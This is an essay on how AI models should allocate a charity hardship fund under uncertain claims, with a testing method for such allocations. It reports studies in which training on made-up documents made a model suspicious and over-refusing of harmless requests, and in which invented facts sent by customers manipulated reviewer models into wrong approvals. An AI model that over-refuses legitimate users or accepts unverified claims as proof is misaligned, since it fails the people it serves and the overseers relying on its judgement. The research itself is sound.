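In the hardship fund, B is the value to Ana of keeping her home, minus what Ben loses by getting 300 dollars instead of 600. C, the harm done if Ana is lying, is smaller because the extra 300 dollars still goes to someone with bills to pay. The harm is mostly that Ben has been treated unfairly and Ana has been rewarded for a lie. Suppose B is 5 and C is 1. The threshold is then 1 / (5 + 1) = 1/6. If 600 tenants report an eviction, 100 need to be telling the truth for the policy to break even, because the total benefit from the true claims (100 × 5) then equals the total harm from the false ones (500 × 1).

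Doubt therefore justifies an even split less often than it might seem. On these numbers, a model should give Ana 900 dollars even if it thinks there is a 50% chance that she is lying. It should go back to 600 each only if it is more than five-sixths sure that her story is false. If the landlord insists on all 900, a compromise of 750 dollars is worse than giving her either 600 or 900.

The formula also fits Anthropic's extreme cases. Refusing when one sender in a million would misuse the answer makes sense only if C is about a million times B. If B is much larger than C, the model can help even when most senders are lying.

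The numbers 5 and 1 are invented, and in practice a model also has to guess p. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) show that this guess can depend on what the model's training text says about people. They trained copies of an open model, Qwen3-32B, on made-up articles and reports about how people use chatbots. The documents covered the same 1,625 scenarios but gave the users different motives. The copy trained on documents about exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. When requests were ambiguous, it was just as suspicious of a user with a record of well-meant requests as of one with a bad record.

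The suspicious copy was also worse at deciding whom to help. On a scale from 0 for refusal to 1 for full help, it scored 0.79 on harmless requests, compared with 0.87 for the original model. It scored 0.27 on malicious requests, compared with 0.03 for the original. Kumar and colleagues distorted this model on purpose, but they found the stated beliefs began to shift even when such documents made up only 1% of the training text.

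A charity that has audited earlier claims has a much better estimate of p than the model does, and can put it in the system prompt. It should give one figure for everyone, because a separate figure for each nationality would make honest tenants from some countries less likely to be believed. OpenAI's fairness rule is meant to prevent this kind of group inference.

### When lying pays

So far, p has been fixed. But if the model gives an extra 300 dollars to everyone who mentions an eviction, tenants will eventually notice. Suppose 100 tenants face eviction and all of them mention it. The table shows what happens as more tenants who don't face eviction make the same claim. The last column shows a policy of paying only tenants who can prove their case, assuming that 80 of the 100 can, that no false claim gets through and that checking costs nothing.

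| False claims | Share that are true (p) | Gain from believing everyone | Gain from paying only proven claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 | 480 | 400 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 400 | 400 |
| 300 | 0.25 | 200 | 400 |
| 500 | 0.17 | 0 | 400 |
| 700 | 0.13 | −200 | 400 |

A charity that sees only 20 false claims might expect to gain 480 from believing everyone. If that policy attracts another 680 false claims, the charity loses 200 instead. The relevant p is therefore the one the policy will produce, which may be much lower than the one in last year's records. Refusing everyone abandons the 100 tenants who are about to lose their homes. It isn't stable either, because once lying stops working, the few claims that still arrive will mostly be true.

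Anthropic's constitution, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, generally favors good judgement over fixed rules. It makes an exception where the lack of a firm commitment would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. A fund that pays tenants more for sadder stories creates that incentive. A rule that no tenant gets more than an even share without an eviction notice is crude, but tenants can't get around it by writing a better letter.

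In the table, that rule also shuts out 20 honest tenants who would each have gained 5, a loss equal to 100 false payments. If there are fewer than 100 false claims, the charity does better by believing everyone. Charities may be slow to notice this, because an audit can reveal a false payment but probably won't reveal a tenant who was turned away for lack of papers and then evicted.

### Asking, conditional answers and proof

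The easiest remedy is for the model to ask Ana how much she owes, by when and to whom. An honest tenant can answer at once, but a dishonest one can invent an answer, so asking helps only if the answers include something a person can check, such as the landlord's phone number.

Models sometimes treat a person's unverified claim as proof. In *The Follow-Up Effect*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models review 130 refund requests, insurance claims and similar cases, each missing one piece of evidence that the rules required. The prompt labelled the customer's messages as unverified. Emotional appeals, arguments and insults raised wrong approvals by at most 3.1 percentage points. An invented fact that filled the gap had a larger effect, raising wrong approvals by 6 to 22 points in the four families of smaller models tested when extended reasoning was switched off.

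The same invented fact also worked better when the customer added it later. In one case, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected an insurance claim for lack of proof of purchase. The customer replied that a receipt was attached, although there was none, and the model approved the claim. When the original request included the same words, the model rejected the claim. This is an error no matter how much the model should trust customers, because the evidence was equally good both times.

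To rule out the earlier rejection as the cause, Yao and colleagues sent the invented fact after a reply that said only "Noted." In six of seven combinations of model and reasoning setting, the models still approved the request more often than when the fact was part of it, by up to 43 points. The gap reappeared in four of the seven in a repeat of the test. The largest model tested, GPT-6.1 Sol, never approved a request that it should have rejected.

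Promising to consider more information can make a model more likely to approve a request supported by an invented fact. When the reviewer's reply made this promise and the customer then sent an invented fact, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash without reasoning approved 92% of the requests. It approved 39% when the same fact was the only note on a new request. A model that asks Ana for details should therefore pass her answer to the caseworker as something to check.

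A second remedy is a conditional answer, such as "900 dollars for Ana if the eviction notice is genuine, and otherwise 600 each. Please look at the notice before paying." This hardly burdens an honest tenant who has a notice, and it lets someone who can check the notice do so. It works only if a person reads the answer before the money is paid. Anthropic tells Claude that it need not act as the last line of defence against misuse, because the company and the businesses using the model can have their own safeguards. That reassurance doesn't apply if the charity has connected the model directly to its bank account and checks nothing itself.

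The third remedy is for the charity to verify claims and give the model only the results. Yao and colleagues recommend this, with a separate system confirming each receipt before it enters the verified record. They also tried simply telling the model that everything the customer writes is unverified. In three of the four model families, this cut approvals of requests that added invented facts after a rejection to about 5% or less. But Claude Haiku 5.5, when run without extended reasoning, also rejected more honest customers. Its approval rate for requests whose records did contain the missing evidence fell from 86% to 77%.

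The study's reviewers had to approve or reject each request and couldn't ask for documents. The rules also required verified evidence, so every approval based on a customer's word counted as a mistake. A hardship fund may sensibly choose a looser rule, because some people in real trouble have no papers. A tenant who pays cash may have no lease, and someone who has fled a violent partner may have left everything behind. Their claims on the fund are as strong as anyone's, so turning them away is unfair even when a strict rule does the most good overall.

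The charity can do better by also accepting weaker evidence from tenants without documents, such as a text message from the landlord or a phone call with a neighbour. If it then pays 15 of the 20 honest ones, along with 30 false claims, the gain rises from 400 to 400 + 15 × 5 − 30 × 1 = 445. Proof may also arrive too late to stop an eviction, so if a claim is likely enough to be true, the charity can pay first and check afterwards.

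A caseworker who has met Ana may be better able to judge whether a text message is convincing than a model that has read her form. *Street-Level AI* (2025) compared language models' rankings of homeless households with two standard scoring methods and with service providers' actual decisions. It concludes that the results cast serious doubt on replacing front-line workers with AI in decisions like these.

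The charity can also discourage lying by sending the 900 dollars straight to the landlord, since a tenant who owes no rent would then gain little by inventing an eviction. Ana can get help this way without a lease or a formal notice, as long as her landlord confirms the debt and accepts the payment.

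## Wording, order, template and persona

Ana's story about her landlord matters if it is true, but a prompt also has many features that seem to have nothing to do with either claimant, such as which application comes first, whether the form calls Ana "Applicant 1" or "Applicant A", what amount the charity's software has already filled in for her award, and what character the system prompt gives the model. If a feature is neither a reason to divide the money differently nor evidence of such a reason, Ana should get 900 dollars with or without it.

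In most experiments on such features, people or models judge an act, choose between two harms, or play a strategic game in which the best choice depends on what other players will do, rather than dividing something. The distributive tasks are the dictator games, some choices between candidates for a promotion or a mortgage, a few questions about public aid and, in part, the ultimatum game. Results don't always carry over between kinds of task, because wording can change what a player expects the others to do, and a caseworker dividing a fund has no other players to predict.

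### Order

The order in which people read moral cases can affect their judgements, even if they are professional philosophers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of hypothetical cases in different orders. One pair came from the trolley problem. In the switch case, someone diverts a runaway vehicle from five people onto a track where it kills one. In the footbridge case, someone saves the five by pushing a person into the vehicle's path. Order changed the judgements of all three groups by similar amounts, and people who read the footbridge case first were more likely to rate the two acts alike. Order also affected which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

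Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, then tested whether reflection or expertise would remove the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to consider other ways of describing the case. The study also tested an effect of wording, in which people prefer a safe rescue plan when they read how many people it will save and a gamble when they read how many will die. The philosophers were as susceptible as everyone else to both order and wording. Reflection didn't help, and neither did familiarity with the cases, a stable prior opinion or expertise on the specific issue.

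In these moral tasks, people judged whole cases one after another, and the order of the cases varied. The corresponding risk for the charity is that Ana's application affects how a model treats Ben's later in the same conversation. Part of that influence may come from an effort to be consistent, which Peters would say is sometimes a good reason. Someone who has just condemned the push may feel bound to condemn the switch as well. But then whichever case comes first sets the standard for both, which is arbitrary even if the second step is reasonable. Giving each application its own conversation prevents this, but it also means that the model can't follow any real precedent from earlier applications.

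The order of two options within one prompt also affects what models choose. The models Rozado tested tended to favour whichever person was listed first when choosing who should get a promotion or a mortgage.

A careless test can make that habit look like a moral preference. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined an earlier study in which models decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. They found that the study's software had distributed the options unevenly. In the scenarios about age, for example, "Case 1" spared the older people about three times as often as the younger ones, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would seem to favor older people. When Oh and Demberg changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 7B nearly always gave either "(B)" or an invalid answer, and almost all its apparent values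 reversed.

### Labels and templates

Oh and Demberg then balanced the options and put the same dilemmas to four open models in 16 formats. The table shows how many valid answers differed from those in the original format after some of the edits. The last row shows how many dilemmas got the same answer in all 16 formats.

| Edit | Llama 2 7B (%) | Mistral 7B (%) | Llama 3 8B (%) | Llama 3.1 70B (%) |
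|---|---|---|---|---|
| "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2" | 53.2 | 38.3 | 36.4 | 19.8 |
| The two cases swapped | 51.7 | 78.2 | 43.1 | 19.3 |
| Double bars between the parts of the prompt | 25.4 | 11.5 | 28.2 | 10.9 |
| The instruction to answer in one word put as a question | 69.0 | 8.8 | 30.2 | 11.3 |
| *Same answer in all 16 formats* | 0 | 0.01 | 1.3 | 12.6 |

Random guessing between two options would change about half the answers. Mistral changed more, 78.2%, because it tended to choose the same label even when the cases swapped labels, which meant choosing the other case.

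The last row is a strict test. If each of 15 edits independently changed only 10% of answers, about 21% (0.9¹⁵) would survive all of them. Some answers would also have changed without any edit, because the models chose their words partly at random, and the comparison has no baseline of repeated prompts to show how many. The missing baseline matters because Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that trivial edits to Reddit posts changed about as many verdicts as asking again did. Still, random variation can't explain why swapping the cases changed Mistral's answers so much more often than adding double bars did.

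The four models are old and mostly small, and none of them was dividing money. The most useful finding for a hardship fund is probably that the models answered with high accuracy across the formats when the choice was simply between killing people and sparing them, but gave unstable answers when there were strong reasons on both sides or little difference between the options. If that pattern holds for money, the template will hardly affect an application from someone about to lose her home, but it may determine which of two tenants with nearly equal claims gets help, where a lottery would be fairer.

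### Amounts and units

The clearest evidence on how wording affects distributive choices comes from *Benevolent Dictators?* by Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), who had eight models play the dictator game and varied the system prompt, the amount and the unit one at a time. To avoid relying on one phrasing, they wrote ten neutral versions of the instructions by hand and ran each ten times. The models were GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 Mini, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, all now well behind the best models.

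Most of the models usually split the money equally, whereas people in such games give away about 28% on average. When the models departed from an equal split, they mostly gave away more than half, except Qwen, which more often favoured itself. DeepSeek and Claude hardly moved from an even split whatever changed, while Gemini, Grok and to some extent Mixtral were erratic.

Gemini gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin". These are two names for the same currency, and the number of coins was the same, so the difference is an error on any view of fairness.

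Most of the other changes in this part of the study are less clean tests, as Einwiller and colleagues acknowledge. Ten bitcoins are worth far more than ten dollars, and ten litres of water might be worth more than either to a thirsty person. Gemini also became more generous as the amount grew, whereas people tend to become less generous, but neither pattern is obviously a mistake.

The size of a fund can be a good reason to change the shares. Suppose the charity follows the rule of paying urgent bills first and splitting the rest equally, and only Ana has an urgent bill, for 900 dollars. If the fund holds X dollars, and X is at least 900, her share is

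y = (900 + (X − 900) / 2) / X = 1/2 + 450/X

With 1,200 dollars in the fund she gets 87.5% of it, and with 12,000 she gets about 54%. Her rent is the same in both cases, but it uses up much less of the larger fund. Her share should stay at 87.5% if the prompt describes the 1,200 dollars as 120,000 cents, because the amount is the same. A test of units should convert every figure in the prompt, including the rent, or it will change the facts by accident.

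### Names for a game, and new options

In three large experiments, Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues (2012, *Do people care about social context?*) found that people in dictator games didn't respond to labels such as the name of the game. Labels do affect behaviour in many games with several decision-makers, but it is hard to say why, because someone who hears that a game is about community may become kinder or may only expect the other players to be kind. A dictator has nobody else's decision to predict, so a label can affect the choice only by changing what the dictator wants.

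By contrast, Bergh and Wichardt (2022), in *Mine or ours*, found that small variations in the instructions for a dictator game changed how people saw the task and how much they gave. The two results are compatible if some instructions do more than name the game. For instance, a sentence that makes the money sound shared gives the dictator a reason to hand some over. Anyone who thinks, like Nozick, that ownership determines who may decide would consider that sentence relevant.

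Adding an option is harder to classify. In experiments that John List published in 2007 and Nicholas Bardsley in 2008, some dictators could only give money to the other player, while others could also take money from them. Dictators gave less when they could also take.

Adding an option to take money changes the possible outcomes, whereas framing in the strict sense changes only how they are described. Studies that describe the same set of final splits as either giving or taking are a purer test of framing, and their results are mixed. But the option to take can still seem irrelevant to a dictator who doesn't use it. If he would give two dollars out of ten when he couldn't take anything, he can still give two when taking is allowed. If he now gives nothing and takes nothing, an option he rejected has changed his choice.

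The best explanation for the drop in giving is that the option to take money changes what it means to keep everything. In the ordinary game, keeping everything is the most selfish thing a dictator can do. When he can also take the other player's money, keeping everything shows restraint, and he can feel fairly decent without giving anything. The option may also suggest that the other player's money isn't securely theirs. Both are sensible things for the dictator to notice, so the drop doesn't prove that people are confused, though it does make ordinary dictator games a poor measure of people's general generosity.

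Neither point applies to a caseworker with a hardship fund. If someone adds "give Ana nothing and charge her 100 dollars for the paperwork" to the list of options, giving her 600 dollars may look kinder by comparison, but she still owes 900 dollars. A new option should change the recommendation only if it is better than the old ones or reveals something about the fund.

### Two descriptions of one vote

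By far the largest wording effect in these studies comes from a strategic task. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked 82 models to choose option A or option B in a vote where some of the voters might die. They gave each model two descriptions of the vote, 20 times each. The models chose B in 4.3% of their answers when the description began from the individual voter's survival, and in 68.8% when it described what would happen to the group. Excluding refusals and other unusable answers, the figures are 4.5% and 76.5%.

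Wang and Zhang regard the two descriptions as logically equivalent. They are close, but each omits something that the other includes.

| Situation | Individual description | Group description |
|---|---|---|
| Who votes | Every living human | Not stated |
| Most people choose A | A-voters survive and B-voters die | B-voters die; A-voters' survival is only implied |
| Most people choose B | A-voters survive; B-voters' survival is only implied | Everyone survives |
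| Exact tie | A-voters survive; B-voters' survival is only implied | Not stated |

A tie hardly matters when billions of people vote, but the group description doesn't mention billions, and a tie is quite likely in a vote between two people. A careful reader would probably fill the gaps the same way both times, so these omissions alone don't seem enough to explain a difference of more than 60 percentage points.

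The models' expectations about other voters may explain more of it. Choosing A is safe under both descriptions, and if everyone chooses A, nobody dies. The main reason to choose B is to protect others who choose it by helping them reach a majority. That reason is strong if many people are likely to choose B and weak if almost nobody is. The individual description begins with the guarantee that A-voters will survive, which makes a B majority less likely. A model that predicts how people will react to each text could therefore change its vote without any inconsistency in its values. The models had to answer with a single letter, so the data can't show whether they reasoned this way. Because the case for B depends on how others are likely to vote, Wang and Zhang's description of B as the more cooperative choice is doubtful.

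The effect also varied a good deal between developers. Mistral's models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while DeepSeek's went from 25% to 35%, an increase that could be due to chance. In an exploratory comparison, answers with extended reasoning chose B 0.3% of the time under the first description and 25.4% under the second. Without extended reasoning, the figures were 5.4% and 81.1%. Reasoning may have helped the models detect that the two votes were nearly the same, although the comparison wasn't designed to test that.

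The study shows that a short rewrite can reverse a model's answer when the situation is ambiguous. It is not evidence that a rewrite would move 64% of a hardship fund from Ana to Ben. Nobody in the vote was dividing anything, and the caseworker doesn't need to guess what billions of strangers will do.

### Pre-filled answers

Software often fills in a value before anyone has made a decision. The charity's form might show 600 dollars in the box for each applicant because its designer had to put something there.

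Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, measured how strongly such a number shifts a model's choice toward it in two four-player games. In one, each player takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared pool, which loses value if the group takes too much. In the other, each player contributes between 0 and 30 tokens to a joint project, which succeeds only if the contributions reach 60. Both games affect how much everyone ends up with, but they are mainly strategic, because each player's best choice depends on what the other three choose.

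For a pre-filled number d, the researchers calculated

pull = P(model answers d when d is pre-filled) − P(model answers d when nothing is pre-filled)

A pull of 0 means the pre-filled number made no difference, and a pull of 1 means the model went from never giving that answer to always giving it. Each prompt first stated the number as the player's choice for the round, then added one of four sentences. The table shows the average pull for seven models: GPT-5.1, three sizes of GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 9B.

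| What the added sentence told the model | Shared pool | Joint project |
|---|---|---|
| The value is pre-selected, and you can change it | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| The value is pre-filled, and you may keep it or choose another | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| The value is shown by default; select whatever you prefer | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| The system suggests this value; choose your preferred number | 0.70 | 0.32 |

All four sentences leave the model free to choose. Only the last resembles advice, and following advice can be reasonable when the adviser may know more. In the joint project, though, the suggestion influenced the model's choices less than a number that was merely pre-selected.

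Some individual models changed much more than the averages. One of the numbers in the pool game was 26, which is not good play by any standard. The group does best if each player takes about 11.5, and if everyone takes about 18.4, no player can gain by changing only their own choice. GPT-5.4 answered 26 with a probability of 27% when the prompt called the number pre-selected and 88% when it called it pre-filled. With 18 in the box, Llama 3.3's probability of giving that number was 99% after the first sentence and 0% after the third.

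The third sentence had the least influence on average in both games, but it weakened the effect of good suggestions as well as bad ones, including one close to the best number for the group. That makes it a poor remedy for a charity whose software fills in a figure that its trustees have approved. Leaving the box blank or saying where the figure came from would be better. The model has a reason to follow the number in "The trustees' usual award for an eviction is 900 dollars", but not the one in "600 (default)".

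Resisting defaults in one of these games also doesn't mean a model will resist them in another. GPT-5.4 had an average pull of 0.63 in the pool after the first sentence and 0.04 in the project, while Llama 3.3 had 0.35 and 0.96. Montero-Porras and colleagues switched off the GPT models' extended reasoning and could test only models that reveal the probabilities of their answers, which excluded Claude and Gemini. The pull was weaker when the players had only three numbers to choose from. A stray number may therefore sway a model more when it can split a fund into any whole-dollar amounts than when it chooses which of two people gets a flat.

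### Unrelated emotion

A model may take Ana's fear of losing her home into account, because it is part of how the eviction affects her. A caseworker's remark that the office smells of rotten food shouldn't affect the decision, since it has no bearing on anyone's rent.

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 30 short stories and 30 pictures of this second kind. A third were pleasant, such as a story about a picnic; a third were neutral, such as one about getting ready for work; and a third were unpleasant, such as one about a foul smell. They put these before moral questions and measured how much the probabilities of a model's answers changed. The idea comes from psychology, where some experiments have found that people are more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower.

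In dilemmas with no clearly right answer, the stories changed the probability of a given choice by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. In easy cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories made Llama 3.2 3B about 30 points less likely to choose the moral action.

That figure compares an unpleasant story with no story at all. Compared with a neutral story, unpleasant ones lowered the probability by at most 9 points in any model, so most of Llama's drop came from adding any story to the prompt. Mood mattered much more when Gemma 3 4B judged other people's everyday behaviour. Unpleasant stories made it 48 points more likely to call an act wrong than no story did, and 53 points more likely than neutral stories did. Testers need a neutral story as the comparison to isolate the effect of emotion, and a prompt without a story to find out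 whether irrelevant text matters.

When the models judged longer cases, which were real quarrels from Reddit, the stories still changed their verdicts, but the direction was less predictable and varied from model to model. An application with two pages of background is probably closer to those posts than to a one-sentence dilemma.

Some of the stories may have been partly relevant. Shaw and colleagues removed extreme ones, such as a death in the family, which might excuse someone from an ordinary duty. But one of the stories described a roommate who didn't care about cleanliness, and Qwen3 4B's written reasoning used that experience to predict what the person would do next. The model seems to have confused predicting what an annoyed person would do with judging what they ought to do, and the researchers suggest that training on ordinary human text may encourage this.

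Telling the models to ignore irrelevant circumstances didn't reliably reduce the effect, and it made the effect larger in Gemma and Llama. Extended reasoning made little difference in the one small model where the researchers tried it. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the main experiment, was less affected than the others. None of the tasks was distributive, so we still don't know how many dollars a bad smell would cost Ana. The caseworker can avoid the problem by leaving the remark out.

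### Three kinds of persona

Whether a persona should change how a model divides resources depends on what the persona contains. Some personas are instructions, such as "be generous", and others give the model a role with duties, such as "you administer this fund". Either kind can justify a different division. The rest only add details such as a name or a hobby, which should never change the division.

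| Text in the system prompt | Kind | What should happen in the hardship fund |
|---|---|---|
| "Be generous." | Instruction | Depends on what the charity means by it |
| "You administer this fund and must keep 300 dollars in reserve." | Office | Only 900 dollars is available, so Ana's rent may take all of it |
| "You are a veteran auditor and must see proof of every debt." | Office | Ask for the eviction notice; no change once it is confirmed |
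| "You are a veteran auditor." | Unclear | Perhaps more questions, but no change in what a proven need is worth |
| "You are Margaret, and you love gardening." | Decoration | No change |

The instruction "be generous" doesn't by itself favour either tenant, because the fund has 1,200 dollars and giving more to Ana means giving less to Ben. It could sensibly mean that the charity should spend the whole fund this month, or that the model should give tenants the benefit of the doubt. In a dictator game the instruction has an obvious meaning, because the model can give away more of what it holds. So if a persona makes a model generous in that game, a charity may learn little from this about how the model would divide a fund.

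A model's role changes the division through the duties that come with it. A model that speaks for Ben at an appeal, for example, may argue for more than the fund's administrator should give him. The charity can set some of these duties, such as telling its administrator to keep a reserve, but OpenAI's fairness rule still forbids a role whose duty is to favour men.

To classify a mixed persona, it helps to rewrite it as plain instructions. "Margaret, a retired judge who loves gardening and hears both sides before deciding" becomes "hear both sides before deciding", and the other details should make no difference. If no instructions remain, the whole persona should make no difference. Sometimes, though, the user is asking how the persona would answer. A researcher who tells a model to answer as a typical Norwegian spectator wants a prediction about Norwegians. Norwegians and Americans divide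 money differently on average, so the answer should change with the nationality. A charity that calls its assistant Ingrid isn't asking for a prediction about Norwegians, so the name shouldn't affect the answer.

Real system prompts are usually long and mix different kinds of text. Einwiller and colleagues compared an empty prompt and three short ones, such as "You are a helpful assistant", with longer prompts that four companies had reportedly written for their own products. The short prompts made little difference to how the models played the dictator game, except in Mixtral. DeepSeek's prompt made several models more generous, including GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini and DeepSeek's own, and Grok's had a similar effect on GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini. Claude's prompt had no significant effect on any model. (The paper gives conflicting accounts of Llama.) Because each long prompt contains many sentences,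 the experiment can't identify which ones changed the split, or whether any gave the models a reason to be generous. A charity that switches from one company's product to another's may get different divisions even if its own instructions stay the same.

A mood that has nothing to do with the claimants is another kind of decoration. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave models emotions in two ways. One was a prompt that told the model to take on a feeling such as sadness. The other was activation steering, which adds a direction to a model's internal activations while it runs. The researchers used a direction they associated with the emotion, and the prompt didn't mention any feeling. Most of the main results are for Qwen3 4B, a small model, with extended reasoning switched on.

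Two of the tasks were distributive. In the dictator game, Qwen3 had between 5 and 15 dollars and could give away any whole-dollar amount. Sadness made it give more, as it does in some experiments with people. In the other task, it read about people in financial trouble, such as a patient who needed 225 dollars for home oxygen, and decided whether public assistance should rise or fall. In such cases, angry people tend to recommend less help and sad people tend to recommend more. The emotional prompt didn't consistently change Qwen3's answers. Steering it toward either sadness or anger made it recommend more help. Anger often had the same effect in other models, perhaps because the "anger" direction included outrage on behalf of the person in need.

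Tak and colleagues also used the ultimatum game, which is only partly distributive because a player who rejects a low offer is punishing the player who made it. Sadness and disgust made Qwen3 reject unfair offers more often, which again matches human studies.

The study counts a shift as aligned when it goes in the same direction as in people. That standard suits a researcher who wants to simulate human behaviour, but a caseworker needs a model whose choices don't shift with emotion. The oxygen costs 225 dollars whether the reader is sad, angry or neither, so a model that copied the human pattern perfectly would make the kind of error the charity wants to avoid.

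Steering provides better evidence than prompting that an irrelevant internal state can change a division. A prompt that tells a model to be frightened is close to an instruction to act frightened, and a model that obeys may only be doing as it was told. In a separate gambling task, even a prompt for mild fear stopped Qwen3 from gambling almost entirely, whatever the odds. Steering usually had smaller effects, but it gives the model no words about emotion, so the model can't be obeying an instruction of this kind.

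Extended reasoning made models' choices more consistent with the standard axioms of rational choice, such as the requirement that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. But reasoning models also showed human-like effects of emotion more reliably. In the dictator game, sadness raised giving across the reasoning models, while the results without reasoning were weaker and more varied. Reasoning gives a model more opportunity to discount an irrelevant mood, but also to build an argument on it.

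## Testing for both kinds of error

Before a charity lets a model divide its hardship fund, it needs to know whether the model's allocations stay the same when only the application form's layout changes, and whether they change when an applicant reports an eviction. Most audits of race and gender test only whether irrelevant details change a model's decisions.

### Where the two tests come from

Programmers often can't say exactly what a program should output, but they can say how the output should change when the input does. Metamorphic tests check for this expected relationship. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapts the idea to software that processes language, in a method called CheckList. Its invariance tests change the input in ways that shouldn't affect the answer, and its directional tests change it in ways that should shift the answer in a known direction.

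One of the programs tested in "Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList" was Google's tool for rating the sentiment of a text, which was tried on tweets to airlines. Replacing one place name with another changed 20.8% of its ratings. Adding a hostile phrase such as "You are lame" made 34.6% of them noticeably more positive. In a separate experiment, people using CheckList, the paper's testing method, wrote twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

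Neither kind of test requires a correct answer for each case, which suits distributive choices because few moral views give an exact figure. But before a charity can use CheckList's directional tests, the tester has to change them to require that the share actually moves when a relevant fact changes. Google's tool failed only when its rating moved the wrong way, so a program whose rating stayed the same after "You are lame" was added would have passed. A model that always splits the fund equally would pass too.

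### Building the test

1. Write the base cases. Real applications with the identifying details changed are a good source. Ana's share needs room to rise and fall, and some of the cases should concern prizes or loans.
2. List the changes and label each one for each base case before running anything: no change, up, down or contested. An eviction should raise Ana's share of a hardship fund but not of a prize. Where a range is defensible, such as "at least 900 dollars", write that down too.
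3. Generate the pairs. A script can insert every change into every base case, but a person should read the results, because an edit can alter a fact by accident. A new address might put Ana outside the district that the fund serves.
4. Put each pair into several templates and list the applicants in both orders. After finding that option labels changed models' moral answers, Oh and Demberg recommended this kind of variation and balancing, according to Scimex's *Chatbots make inconsistent moral judgements*.
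5. Run every prompt many times, each time in a new conversation. Run the unchanged prompt in two separate batches, to see how much the answers differ when nothing has changed.
6. Score the irrelevant and relevant pairs separately.

### Two scores

Let ȳ(x) be Ana's average share over one batch of runs on case x, and let ȳ₁(x) and ȳ₂(x) be the averages from the two batches of the unchanged prompt. The score for irrelevant changes is

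invariance error = average of |ȳ(x′) − ȳ₁(x)| − average of |ȳ₂(x) − ȳ₁(x)|

The second term removes the part of the first that is due to chance. Suppose a model ignores everything irrelevant, but its awards vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 120 dollars. The first term will still average about 43 dollars with 10 runs in each batch, and about 21 dollars with 40. A tester who left out the second term would report this chance variation as bias.

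Subtracting it makes small real effects look even smaller. With 10 runs per batch, a true effect of 54 dollars would raise the score by only about 20. More runs reduce the problem. If the tester suspects an error that always goes the same way, such as favouring whoever comes first, it is better to also average the changes with their signs kept.

For pairs of prompts that differ in a relevant fact, the tester reports the proportion in which the share moved in the right direction and the average size of the move, counting moves in the wrong direction as negative. A move should count only if it is larger than the differences between repeats of the same prompt. Otherwise, if a model ignores every relevant fact but its answers vary at random, the share will still move in the right direction about half the time.

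The average award can be right even when some awards are too small to meet the need. If tenants each owe 900 dollars and a model gives half of them 800 and the other half 1,000, the average is 900, but half the tenants still lose their homes. The tester should therefore also count how often the award falls in the range chosen in advance.

### Three invented models

The table shows how many dollars Ana's award changes in a tiny test of three invented models. The first row gives the gap between two batches of the same prompt.

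| Change | Expected | Always equal | Erratic | Well-behaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, same prompt again | None | 0 | 60 | 10 |
| Ben's application comes first | None | 0 | −200 | −20 |
| "Applicant A" instead of "Applicant 1" | None | 0 | +140 | +10 |
| The caseworker mentions the weather | None | 0 | +80 | 0 |
| Ana faces eviction | Up | 0 | +400 | +300 |
| Ben needs 300 dollars of taxis because of a disability | Down | 0 | +100 | −150 |
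| The money is a prize and Ben won it | Down | 0 | −600 | −600 |
| *Invariance error* | | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| *Moves the right way* | | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| *Average move the right way* | | 0 | 300 | 350 |

The erratic model moves an average of 140 dollars across the three irrelevant changes, or 80 after subtracting the 60 that appears anyway. On relevant facts it moves an average of (400 − 100 + 600) / 3 = 300 dollars, which is not far below the well-behaved model's 350, so that figure alone would make it look fairly good.

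A single pass rate doesn't show which kind of error a model makes. Suppose a larger test has 40 irrelevant pairs and 60 relevant ones, and each model behaves as it does in the table. The equal splitter passes all 40 irrelevant pairs but none of the relevant ones. The erratic model passes two thirds of the relevant pairs, which is also 40, but none of the irrelevant ones. Both score 40%, although the equal splitter has to learn to respond to relevant facts and the erratic model has to learn to ignore irrelevant ones.

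The proportion of relevant to irrelevant pairs can also reverse a ranking. With 90 irrelevant pairs and 10 relevant ones, the equal splitter scores 90%. A model that gets every relevant pair right but a fifth of the irrelevant ones wrong scores 82%, even though most charities would be better off with it.

### Testing the size of the response

A single pair shows little about whether a model responds more strongly to stronger reasons. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), by the philosopher Seth Lazar with Elena Ajayi and Angelica Chowdhury, tested this with "ladders" of seven versions of a statement, each giving a stronger reason to choose it than the last. A model chose between each version and a fixed alternative 20 times, and it should have picked the ladder's statement more often at every step. Pairing each of 100 ladders with each of 30 alternatives gave 3,000 seven-step sequences per model.

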